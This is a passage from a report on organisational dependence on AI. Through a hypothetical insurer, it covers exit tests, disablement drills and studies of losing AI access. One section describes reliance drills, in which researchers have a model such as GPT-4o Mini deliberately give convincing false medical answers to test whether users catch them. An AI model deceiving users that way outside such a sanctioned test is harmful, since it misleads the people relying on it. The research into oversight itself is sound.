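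If the Act does apply, the insurer can take the data it put in, the data it got out and the related metadata. That should include its prompts, P's answers and probably the logs. The insurer can't demand P's trade secrets, so P could probably refuse to hand over the fine-tuned model. The Act also can't make Q's model suit the insurer's claims. Because the customer starts the process, the Act offers little help if P closes the account overnight.

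### Exit clauses in the contract

The contract can fill some of these gaps. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals*, a law firm's advice to company lawyers, assumes that a customer often can't take the provider's model when it leaves. It recommends instead securing the fine-tuning examples, the prompts and system instructions, the test cases and results used to measure quality, and the logs. It also suggests that the contract give the customer clear rights to embeddings and search indexes, and require the provider to cooperate with its successor at rates agreed in advance. The customer's bargaining position is usually strongest before signing, so that is the time to ask for these terms.

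Some of these clauses determine whether the insurer can run an exit test. If it has no right to keep P's answers, it can't compare them with Q's unless it pays P to process the old claims again. If P's terms forbid using its answers to train another model, the insurer may be unable to use its stock of examples to tune Q's model.

Morgan Lewis' *Digital Dependency and Key Considerations in Outsourcing Deals* adds the option of escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the software's source code and releases it under agreed conditions. Escrow would protect the insurer's access to ordinary claims software better than its access to P's model. Even if P agreed to deposit the model, the insurer would need suitable hardware and people who could run it.

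Most exit clauses take effect only when the contract ends. The PRA expects firms and their suppliers to support the testing of exit plans while the arrangement is still in force, so the insurer should also get P to agree to help with rehearsals. Otherwise the insurer may terminate the contract and only then find that nobody has tried the export function.

### Why a passed test can mislead

Suppose the insurer completes a full cutover in 60 working days, or 84 calendar days, and meets all four criteria. It has shown that it could leave P while everything else was working. The dependency graph showed that both P and Q rely on cloud company C, which was running throughout the test. The ECB's guide lists multiple cloud providers as a safeguard only if their data centres do not overlap. A test can't reveal the overlap unless its scenario includes the failure of C.

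The substitute can also change after it passes. Q may retire the model that the insurer tested or alter it without notice. Shelby recommends checking a model's answers against a fixed set of test cases, with the threshold for failure set in advance. He is writing about the model in daily use, but the same check works for the substitute. The insurer already has 2,000 graded claims and could run them through Q's model every quarter and after every announced update.

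The most serious problem is that a planned exit is much easier than a sudden one. During the rehearsal, P kept working for the whole 60 days while engineers connected Q. If P had closed the account on the first day, the handlers would have fallen 500 claims behind every working day and ended with a backlog of 30,000. The insurer's impact tolerance for paying claims is two days, so even if it had passed the test, a sudden closure would still have broken that tolerance by the end of the first week. The ECB's guide notes that a cloud provider is technically able to cut off any customer at any time. It relies on continuity measures for the first days of such an event and on exit plans to secure the service in the long term.

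The insurer can make its rehearsal more like a sudden exit by keeping the date secret from most staff and forbidding them to ask P's engineers for help. It can also shorten a real exit by continuing to send Q a tenth of the claims after the test. Moving the rest might then take hours, if Q has agreed to accept the extra load. If no other provider is available, the insurer has to work without AI, which an exit test doesn't rehearse.

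### Watching the time to cutover

Repeating an exit test shows whether leaving is getting harder, which a single pass or fail cannot show. Suppose every six months a team of the same size moves one type of claim to Q, using only the written plan. The first attempt takes 35 days, the second 48 and the third 62. All three are within the 90-day limit, but if the trend continues, the insurer will exceed it in a little over a year. The insurer can start simplifying its prompts or negotiating a longer notice period while it still has time to leave.

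The number of prompts that work unchanged on Q's model is a more sensitive early sign of lock-in than the error rate, where a rise in the gap between P and Q from 2 points to 3 could easily be chance. If 34 of the 40 prompts work unchanged in January and 27 in July, the insurer has seven more to rewrite before it can leave. An engineer can find this out in a few days without disturbing live claims.

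## Disablement drills: working with the AI switched off

In a disablement drill, an organisation switches an AI system off for a planned period and carries on the work without it. During an exit test, by contrast, the hypothetical insurer still has a model from either provider P or provider Q. The drill tests removal, which the insurer has so far priced by assuming that a handler can still settle 20 claims a day without the model. Software companies, hospitals and airlines have long run similar drills on other technology.

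### Google's planned outages

Programs inside Google use a service called Chubby to agree on things such as which of several machines is in charge. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, a Google paper from 2006, reports 61 outages in the equivalent of 700 days of operation, 52 of which lasted less than 30 seconds. Developers therefore tended to treat Chubby as if it were always available. In one team's system, hundreds of machines began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby passed control from one of its own machines to another.

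Google reviewed how teams planned to use Chubby, supplied code that shielded programs from its failures, and studied each outage for ways to make applications less sensitive to the next. Developers often couldn't predict how their services would grow, which limited the reviews and also limits dependency registers.

Google later began taking Chubby down on purpose. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, explains that users rely on the performance they actually get, even if the provider has promised less, and recommends occasionally taking an overly reliable service offline. If real failures in a quarter haven't used up the downtime that Chubby's availability target allows, engineers cause a controlled outage. A team whose program has just begun to depend on Chubby therefore finds out fairly soon what happens when Chubby is unavailable.

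The insurer could borrow this rule. If it wants its AI to be available for a share *A* of the *H* working hours in a quarter, and the AI has already been down for *D* hours, the time left for planned outages is

(1 − *A*) × *H* − *D*

A 99% availability target over 500 working hours allows five hours of downtime. If one hour had already been lost to a real outage, the insurer would switch the model off for another four. That is long enough to expose a program that crashes without the model, but too short to show how handlers would cope on the third day of an outage.

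### Rehearsing a disaster

Google also runs a larger exercise called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT). It began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, and it tests people as well as machines. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes an annual event lasting several days in which Google breaks live systems and stops key staff from helping to fix them.

In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View by shutting down a data centre and disconnecting the campus. Some teams had planned to move their services from the data centre to their own workstations, but the workstations were on the disconnected campus. The outage also broke the login systems, so most teams couldn't use their workstations. Another system, which tracked approvals, moved successfully to a different site, but this didn't help because everyone who could give approvals was in Mountain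 View.

The written plans did little better. During Google's first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40. When a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators while the usual approvers were unavailable, nobody there could find the emergency spending procedure, and an employee offered to put a six-figure sum on his own credit card.

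These are anecdotes that Google chose to publish, so they don't show how often its plans worked. Several of the failures came from the arrangements around a system, such as who could approve a purchase or where a document was kept. Those arrangements seem worth checking, because a dependency graph built from software logs would miss them.

DiRT takes hundreds of staff several days, and it has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. To limit the damage, experts from several teams review each test, every test has a plan for undoing it, and a command centre monitors all the tests in progress. A service whose owners already know it will fail can skip the test and count as having failed, but no service can count as having passed without taking the test.

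### Machines, patient records and aircraft

Netflix runs its drills far more often. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen live virtual machines during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. This gives engineers a strong reason to build services that survive the loss of a machine. But a service usually survives because another copy of the same software takes over, so Chaos Monkey mostly tests replacement. An insurer could run a similar test by randomly redirecting claims from P to Q.

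Hospital drills come closer to removal. When a hospital practises losing its electronic patient records, staff write orders and notes on paper and consult a read-only copy of the records if they have one. The drill continues after the system returns, because somebody has to type the paper notes into it. The insurer faces the same problem with claims that handlers settle by hand. If nobody records them before the automated process restarts, it may pay some of them twice.

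Airline pilots practise flying by hand in simulators. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration also encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. This practice is partly a test, but it is mainly meant to preserve a skill that fades with disuse. A yearly company-wide exercise can't do that for every handler. Handlers would need shorter, more frequent sessions.

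### When the off switch fails

A disablement drill relies on an off switch, which may be faulty. Cloudflare runs a network that sits between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. It has a "killswitch" for quickly disabling any filtering rule that misbehaves. Cloudflare (2025) reports that on the morning of its 5 December 2025 outage, engineers used the killswitch to turn off some internal test rules. They followed the written procedure and had used the killswitch several times before, but never on a rule of the type "execute", which starts a further set of rules.

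The killswitch worked as intended, and the software skipped the test rules. A later step then looked for the results of the skipped rules, found none and crashed. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes. The fault had been in the code for many years. The change that triggered it spread within seconds because it went through a system that updates every server at once, whereas Cloudflare releases new software gradually. *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) includes the heading "Burned by a system designed to improve reliability".

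The insurer's software could easily contain a similar fault. Suppose one setting makes the claims software skip the call to P's model, and engineers have often used it on car claims. But the program that pays health claims needs the model's confidence score for every claim. The first time someone uses the setting on health claims, payments stop, even though 25 handlers are ready to work by hand. The insurer should test the setting on every type of claim in a copy of the system, then on a few live claims, before relying on it in a drill or an emergency.

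A drill should also check that engineers can turn the model back on. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the December outage, admits that the company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed during that outage and a longer one on 18 November. Some of those tools depended on the network that had failed. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 key services, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff practised its emergency procedures in a drill.

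### Planning a drill for an AI system

The precedents suggest most of the decisions an organisation has to make before it switches off an AI system. For its first drill, the insurer might decide as follows.

| Decision | The insurer's choice |
|---|---|
| Process | Claims settlement, including the sorting of letters |
| Expected result | 20 claims a day per handler |
| Scope | 5 of the 25 handlers, picked at random, for 5 working days |
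| Stop rule | End the drill if it leaves more than 750 claims unsettled, or if an urgent claim waits longer than a day |
| Warning to staff | Handlers know the month but not the date |
| Other AI tools | Block chatbot sites and the AI features in office software |
| Measurements | Claims settled, errors, days until output is stable |
| Return of the AI | One week in advisory mode |

The insurer writes down the expected result before the drill because almost any number can look reassuring afterwards. A manager might call 16 claims a day "close to normal" if nobody had predicted 20.

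With the model, five handlers settle 200 claims a day. If they manage 100 without it, the drill will leave 500 claims unsettled by the end of the week. The drill stops if the backlog exceeds 750, and one named person can apply this rule without asking for approval. Because drills can harm customers, the other 20 handlers take any urgent claims.

How much warning to give is harder to decide. A handler who knows the date can print the old manual the day before, which nobody could do before a real outage. But a complete surprise leaves supervisors no time to arrange cover. Google's first DiRT tests were safe and caused no disruption, and it later shut down offices and data centres without notice. The insurer could likewise announce the month at first, then drop the warning once it trusts its stop rule. It could also exclude experts, as Google does, by sending home the one colleague who remembers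 every old policy wording.

The organisers need to block other AI tools because handlers under pressure will turn to whatever is available. If handlers paste medical reports into a free chatbot, the insurer will record a change of provider as work without AI. A network block won't stop someone from using a phone, so the organisers should also ask handlers afterwards which tools they used.

In advisory mode, handlers decide each claim before they see the model's suggestion. The insurer can then compare the two sets of decisions while the handlers are still in practice. Advisory mode also gives engineers time to check that the software has accurately recorded the claims people settled by hand.

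### What the insurer finds

The insurer's impact tolerance for claims is two days, which it translates into a backlog of 2,000 claims, the number it receives in two days. In theory, the backlog grows by 500 claims a day without AI and reaches the limit in four days.

In the drill, the five handlers average 16 claims each a day. At that rate, all 25 handlers would settle 400 claims a day, the backlog would grow by 600 a day, and the insurer would reach its limit in about 3.3 days (2,000 ÷ 600).

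Work was slower at the start of the drill than the average suggests. The table shows what would happen if all 25 handlers worked at the rate measured on each day.

| Day | Claims per handler | Backlog expected on paper | Backlog implied by the drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 500 | 725 |
| 2 | 15 | 1,000 | 1,350 |
| 3 | 17 | 1,500 | 1,925 |
| 4 | 18 | 2,000 | 2,475 |
| 5 | 19 | 2,500 | 3,000 |

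On these figures, the insurer reaches its limit after about 3.1 days, early on the fourth day. The handlers would also be back in practice on the fourth day, if the insurer counts work as stable once a day's output is within 10% of the previous day's.

The slow first days matter most for a sudden outage, but the fifth day is a better guide to the effect of permanent removal. At the fifth day's rate of 19 claims per handler, the insurer would need 53 handlers, which would add 1.4 million euros a year to its wage bill, a little more than the 1.25 million it had estimated. At the first day's rate of 11, it would need 91 handlers, so a one-day drill would greatly exaggerate the cost of removing the AI permanently.

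Notes taken during the drill explain part of the shortfall. P's model normally sorts the letters, and a manager had said that team H could do it by hand. But team H was busy with its own work, so each handler spent half an hour a day sorting letters, enough time to process more than one claim. The insurer can now either remove the untested arrow to team H from the dependency graph or give the team time to sort the letters.

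Speed is only part of the result, since handlers could keep up their old pace by skipping checks. Suppose reviewers find errors in 6% of the 400 claims settled by hand and in 3% of 400 claims that other handlers settled with the model. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. Handlers are probably less accurate without the model, as well as slower, but the drill is too small to estimate the difference in accuracy precisely.

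A sample of five handlers is also too small to estimate output precisely. If the five averaged 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 claims a day, the 95% confidence interval for the average across all handlers would run from about 12 to 20. The insurer would reach its limit after 2.9 to 4 days, so the original estimate could still be nearly right. Drilling five different handlers each quarter would narrow the range and cover everyone in 15 months.

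The drill costs about 15,500 euros: 9,000 for temporary staff to settle the 600 leftover claims, 2,500 for an engineer's week and 4,000 for the reviewers' time. That is little more than a third of the cost of testing Q's model on past cases. These figures understate the cost of recovering from a real outage. Once the model is back, 25 handlers can settle only the 1,000 claims that arrive each day, so a backlog of 2,000 would never shrink without extra work. If the handlers settled 10% more claims a day by working overtime, clearing the backlog would take 20 working days.

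### Does an untested fallback count?

The central claim of Shelby's framework is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". He says a manual fallback needs staff, skill and regular practice, so the "fictional" fallbacks described earlier don't count as controls. A firm that discovers one should reclassify the AI as irreducible, whatever its register records.

Shelby argues from the logic of resilience planning and offers no data on how untested fallbacks perform. Taken literally, the claim is too strong. The insurer had never practised its fallback, which still delivered 80% of what was planned. But nobody could have known that before the drill, and the figure could have been 20%. The claim holds up better as a planning rule that the insurer shouldn't count on a fallback until it has seen it work.

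A drill also shows that the classes in Shelby's matrix depend on how long the outage lasts. The insurer's handlers can keep the backlog within its limit for three days but not for four, so the claims model is degradable in a three-day outage and irreducible in a four-day one. A firm could record each class with the outage length it tested, so that nobody mistakes a three-day fallback for a permanent one.

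### Seventy-two hours without AI

A proposal for high-hazard industries would make the drill a general standard. An institution would have to prove that it could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and within agreed error limits. It would also report how long its staff took to regain safe manual control, how many mistakes they made without AI, and what share of staff had taken part in a drill.

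The main example is an imagined exercise at a chemical plant, where AI helps to run a distillation column. Staff expect to steady the column by hand within 15 to 30 minutes but discover that it could take much longer, partly because a junior operator knows manual control only from training slides. The example is plausible, but no plant supplied the figures. The plant also has independent safety systems that can stop the equipment safely within seconds, whereas the insurer keeps receiving claims whether or not anyone can settle them.

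A common standard would make organisations comparable and give regulators a more specific requirement than "human oversight". But a fixed number of hours would suit some organisations badly. On the drill's daily figures, the insurer would finish three working days with a backlog of 1,925 and pass with 75 claims to spare. If the 72 hours began on a Friday evening, they would include only one working day, and almost any office would pass.

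The length also depends on what the organisation is preparing for. Three days might cover an outage at P, but an order to stop using AI could last for months. The insurer would do better to work out how long it needs to bring in a replacement, then test whether handlers can cover that time. If moving the claims to Q takes ten working days and the handlers can manage for three, the insurer has a gap of seven days, which it can close by keeping Q ready or by keeping more handlers.

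### Planting errors instead of removing the AI

A disablement drill tests what happens when everyone knows the AI is switched off, so it can't show whether users would notice if the AI were running but giving bad advice. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate exercise for that, in which an investigator secretly adds mistakes to an AI system's output and checks whether its users catch them.

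Hunter and colleagues call a user over-reliant if the user tries to follow AI advice on a problem that he or she would solve better alone. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Decide what kind of mistake to plant. It should be hard enough to spot that only an attentive user will catch it, but serious enough to matter.
2. Assess the risk. A surprise test during normal work is more realistic, while a test in a training environment is safer.
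3. Run the drill and record who rejects the faulty advice.
4. Check for harm, both to anyone affected by a mistake that got through and to the users themselves.
5. Correct over-reliance, starting with a warning and moving on to training or changes in how the organisation makes decisions.

The investigator can edit the AI's answers by hand or instruct the model to mislead. In one demonstration, Hunter and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to give a false but convincing answer to a medical exam question. The question described a heart sound typical of a hole between the heart's upper chambers, and the model confidently attributed it to a narrowed valve.

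They also imagine doctors who use AI to draft emails to patients. About one draft in a thousand would contain a small medical error, and the software would stop the doctor from sending it. Doctors could suspend the drills when an email was urgent. But Hunter and colleagues rule out any drill on live nuclear command systems, because misleading an operator there is always too dangerous.

Some of the risks come from the deception itself. Staff who know they may be tricked can become anxious, reject good advice from the software, or switch to an outside chatbot that nobody monitors. Hunter and colleagues recommend explaining each drill to users afterwards. They compare reliance drills to the fake scam emails that many companies send to employees, though they admit the comparison is imperfect.

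At one planted error per 1,000 claims, the insurer would plant one a day, and each handler would meet about ten a year. Hunter and colleagues suggest that users pass only if they report every mistake. A handler who catches 90% of errors would still have a 65% chance of missing at least one of the ten and failing. The insurer would learn more from measuring the whole team's catch rate on about 250 planted errors a year than from flagging individuals.

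Their definition of over-reliance also depends on how well the user would have done without AI, which a reliance drill alone doesn't measure. A handler who approves a wrong settlement isn't over-reliant by their definition if he would have made the same mistake on his own. The insurer can estimate how well handlers do without AI from its disablement drill, where reviewers graded claims that handlers had settled without the model.

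Staff can do well in one kind of drill and badly in the other. Handlers who settle 20 claims a day by hand may still approve bad suggestions when they are busy. Others may catch every planted error but work too slowly to keep up without AI. An organisation that has to withdraw a faulty model needs both abilities among its staff, because someone has to notice the fault and the work has to continue without the model.

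### Published results

No organisation seems to have published the results of a drill in which it switched off a deployed AI system and measured how well people did the same work without it. Google's accounts of Chubby and DiRT concern other technology, and they give anecdotes about failures, not a success rate. In Cloudflare's drill, participants practised emergency access to tools rather than work without AI. Cloudflare published the date and the number of participants, but not how long they took or what went wrong.

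Cloudflare's response to its outages added an AI dependency. The company wrote its engineering rules into a central "Codex", and AI reviewers now check all its code against them and flag possible violations for extra human review. These checks may well prevent another outage like the one in December. Cloudflare could also switch the reviewers off for a day to see how many violations its engineers catch on their own.

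Evidence on reliance drills is just as limited. Hunter and colleagues propose a randomised trial with about 150 medical students, who would answer exam questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. The trial would test whether a drill reduces over-reliance and whether it makes people too suspicious of good advice. They report no results.

Some organisations may have run AI-off drills and kept the results private, since poor results would worry customers and regulators. Publishing even simple figures, such as output on the first and fifth days as a share of normal output, would help other organisations predict their own results.

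### The early sign

A series of drills shows whether an organisation is losing the ability to work without AI. The time until the insurer's backlog reaches its limit of 2,000 claims changes little as that ability declines. If handlers settled 12 claims each instead of 16, the insurer would lose a quarter of its manual capacity, but the time would fall only from 3.3 days to 2.9. Even if they settled none, the backlog would take two days to reach the limit.

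Output per handler is a more sensitive sign, especially on the first day, when lack of practice shows most. If first-day output falls from 11 claims in January to 8 in July while fifth-day output stays at 19, the handlers can still do the work but need longer to remember how. The insurer could then have each of them work without the model one morning a month. At 16 claims a day, a handler would settle 8 that morning instead of 20. Temporary staff would have to settle the remaining 300 claims a month, at a cost of 4,500 euros. If fifth-day output falls as well, practice may not be enough, and the insurer may have to retrain handlers or hire people who already have the skill.

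The insurer also needs to track what it leaves out of each drill. Suppose managers exempt health claims in January because handlers can no longer settle them by hand, and in July exempt car claims as well for the same reason. Handlers might average 16 claims a day in both drills, because only the easier claims remain. Under Google's rule, each exemption would count as a failure, so the insurer would record one failure in January and two in July.

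## Measured effects of losing AI: experiments, outages and bans

Researchers have studied people who lost AI because a government banned it, because the provider had an outage or because an experiment took it away. Some of their results look contradictory only because they measure different losses. The hypothetical insurer's handlers each settled 20 claims a day before they had a model, 40 with it, and 16 in the disablement drill. Going from 40 claims to 16 costs each handler 24 claims a day, which the insurer can split into two parts:

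- help lost: 40 − 20 = 20 claims a day
- ability lost: 20 − 16 = 4 claims a day

Lost ability includes faded skill and the capacity to do chores, such as sorting letters, that the model had taken over. Studies of bans and outages compare work done with AI to work done just after it is removed, so they measure the loss of the AI's help and the loss of ability together. Studies of skill measure only the loss of ability, because they compare unaided work before AI arrived with unaided work afterwards.

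### Programmers during Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April. The order came without warning and neighbouring countries kept the service, so economists could compare Italy with them:

effect of the ban = change in Italy − change in the comparison countries

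If output fell by 8% in Italy and by 5% in France, for example, Italy's ban would account for 3 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if output in both places would have changed equally without the ban.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses data on 8,193 programmers in Italy, Austria and France to measure the effect of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. All of them use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed a company or other organisation in their profile were about 50% less likely to release a finished version of their software. The effect disappeared over the next three working days.

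Releases are rare, however. About 960 of the Italian programmers listed an organisation, and 2.4% of such programmers made a release on a typical day, so the result reflects roughly a dozen fewer releases a day. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no significant change on any measure.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, a study of more than 36,000 users that added Spain to the comparison. This time they recorded whether each user did anything productive on a given day, and found no overall change in the first four working days. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became about 8% more likely to be productive, and projects accepted more of the changes they proposed. The main decline was in closing issues, which are reported bugs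 and other small tasks. An Italian user's chance of closing one on a given day fell by about a third.

Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because its early versions gave wrong answers that they couldn't spot. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted beginners.

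*Beyond Code* (2025) studied the same ban and found the opposite for beginners, whose productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. The table compares the three papers, which all use GitHub account age as a sign of experience.

| Paper | Period | Newer users | Longer-standing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | First 2 working days | Smaller fall in releases, possibly chance | Clear fall in releases |
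| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | First 4 working days | Output up about 8% | No clear change in output, fewer issues closed |
| *Beyond Code* | The ban and 4 weeks after it | Productivity down 15.2% | No significant change |

The length of the period may explain part of the conflict, since a beginner could manage for four days and then get stuck on a problem that ChatGPT would have solved. But the loss continued after ChatGPT came back, which is strange. *Beyond Code* attributes this to a lasting disruption of beginners' work, though something else may have changed for Italian beginners that spring. The 50% figure still circulates, but its writers have replaced the paper it comes from.

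### Why a national average can hide a large loss

Many Italians got round the ChatGPT ban, most simply with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from other EU countries. Use of Tor bridges, a disguised way of connecting to the internet, rose 9–10% over the week. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout.

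GitHub's records also don't show who had used ChatGPT in the first place. If a share *u* of programmers used it, a share *v* of those kept their access, and each of the others lost a share *d* of their output, then

average fall in output = *u* × (1 − *v*) × *d*

Suppose 20% of programmers used ChatGPT, half of them evaded the ban and each of the rest lost 30% of their output. Average output would fall by only 3%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. At the insurer, every handler uses the model (*u* = 1) and a VPN won't restore a suspended account (*v* = 0), so the same loss per user would cut output by 30%. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI and productivity, notes that studies of natural events like this ban often lack detailed data on workers' individual tasks.

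The ban also happened four months after ChatGPT's launch. By February 2026, a single tool, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of all code changes on GitHub, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A similar ban today would affect many more people, who use much better models, so the 2023 results are mainly of historical interest.

### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, studied the same ban's effect on share prices. They rated how much of each Italian company's work ChatGPT could in principle do or improve, and matched the companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, shares in highly exposed companies lost about 9% relative to shares in less exposed ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

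A month of lost work can't explain a fall that large. If a company's shares are worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would lower their value by 1/240, or about 0.4%. Investors were probably also worried about future rules on AI. The share prices of exposed companies did not rebound notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which Bertomeu and colleagues also link to uncertainty about regulation. The exposure rating describes what ChatGPT could do for a company, whether or not anyone there used it.

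The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts, and its abstract no longer mentions the 9% fall. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. This comes closer to measuring a deployer's loss, because both groups were doing the same job and only one had lost ChatGPT. Unlike the GitHub studies, this one also checked whether AI use had fallen. The researchers ran the analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts had used less AI.

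### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Outages are shorter than bans but happen more often. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) measured US share trading while ChatGPT was down. According to Chong's university article about the study, *Generative AI and the stock market*, they found eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours. They also checked the news to make sure no other service had failed at the same times.

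During ChatGPT outages, trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level. The decline did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. The decline was larger for companies that had just published news. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, finds a smaller effect among private investors, whose trading volume fell by 5.6% and number of trades by 6.3%. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, find that hedge funds that adopted AI earned extra returns of 3 to 5% a year, and use outages to test whether AI caused them.

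These studies show that many investors relied on ChatGPT, but a missing trade isn't necessarily a loss. The investor may have made the same trade two hours later, or been better off without it.

A temporary fall in output can be misleading, as a short outage at the insurer would show. The handlers normally settle 250 claims in two hours. If the model is down for that long, they settle 125 by hand and leave the other 125. Once the model returns, a handler can settle five claims an hour, so clearing the backlog takes 25 hours of overtime, which costs 625 euros at 25 euros an hour. An analyst who scaled that up to a year of 250 eight-hour days would put the cost of working without AI at 625,000 euros.

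The insurer itself estimated that the extra handlers would cost 1.25 million, twice as much. The outage looks cheaper because the model comes back and helps clear the backlog. After a permanent removal, handlers would also have to settle those claims by hand, at half the speed. A short outage therefore measures the cost of a delay and gives little information about lock-in. It can also exaggerate the cost of a longer loss, because two hours is too short to find and set up a substitute.

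Substitutes for a given model have become easier to find since 2023, and an investor who loses ChatGPT can now open Claude or Gemini. An outage at one provider may therefore be better evidence of how quickly people can switch models than of how they would manage without any. Some recent outages are also hard to interpret because they took down several services at once. Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 affected ChatGPT along with many other sites, so any fall in output that day could have had several causes.

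*AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, studies Reddit discussions of the ChatGPT outage of December 2024. It describes both emotional attachment to ChatGPT and practical reliance on it. But people who calmly waited for the service to return had little reason to post, and the posts don't show how much work anyone lost.

### Four days without a chatbot

In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up AI chatbots for four working days, to see what people do when they can't just wait an hour for access to return. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use a chatbot, 200 entries in all, and gave an interview afterwards.

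Some participants put tasks off until the study ended or dropped them. Others accepted lower quality, such as a graduate student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. Several underestimated how long their work would take, and one had to rearrange her schedule or work late. They found it awkward to ask colleagues for help, though two said people were more useful than the chatbot had been. Participants also said they understood their work better and felt more ownership of it.

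The study had no comparison group and did not measure output, so it does not show how much work the participants lost. They volunteered and could choose when to take part, and one said she would not have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week. The results are most useful for showing effects that an output count would miss. During an outage, the insurer would have to check quality as well as speed, as in its drill, and follow each postponed claim until someone settled it.

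### Doctors who lose the AI's help

The best-known evidence of lasting skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, they compared 795 examinations from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

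Something other than fading skill may have caused the decline, because the researchers did not assign patients or periods at random. The later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. In a Norwegian trial, doctors found a sizeable polyp in 56% of patients who came for a follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer, but in only 16% of patients with inflammatory bowel disease. At those rates, replacing 15 of every 100 follow-up patients with patients who have inflammatory bowel disease would lower the detection rate by 6 percentage points without any change in skill. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for recorded differences between patients, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

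*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, is the closest study here to a disablement drill. Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found a growth. The Polish study counted adenomas and the Norwegian trial counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

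| Doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they worked without it for others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary. The insurer's drill showed a similar pattern, with output per handler rising from 11 claims on the first day to 19 on the fifth.

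Losing AI may also have affected the experienced Norwegian doctors less because it had not improved their detection, so they had little reason to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors kept learning throughout the trial, which lasted about two years for most of them, and this could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them performed no more than 25 examinations in the last period.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The 95% interval for experienced doctors in Norway includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. A hospital that wants to know the effect on its own doctors would have to measure it. If the hospital expects to lose AI suddenly, the Polish study's timing suits it better, because its doctors would be using AI until that day.

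### Skills that fade and skills that never form

Which skills people lose matters as well as how many. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that they could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A simulator can't fully reproduce a real flight, and the study had no record of the pilots' flying before they used automation.

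If claims handling is similar, the insurer's handlers may still fill in settlement forms quickly but be unsure which policy clause applies. Reviewers could check this in a drill by recording the type of each error.

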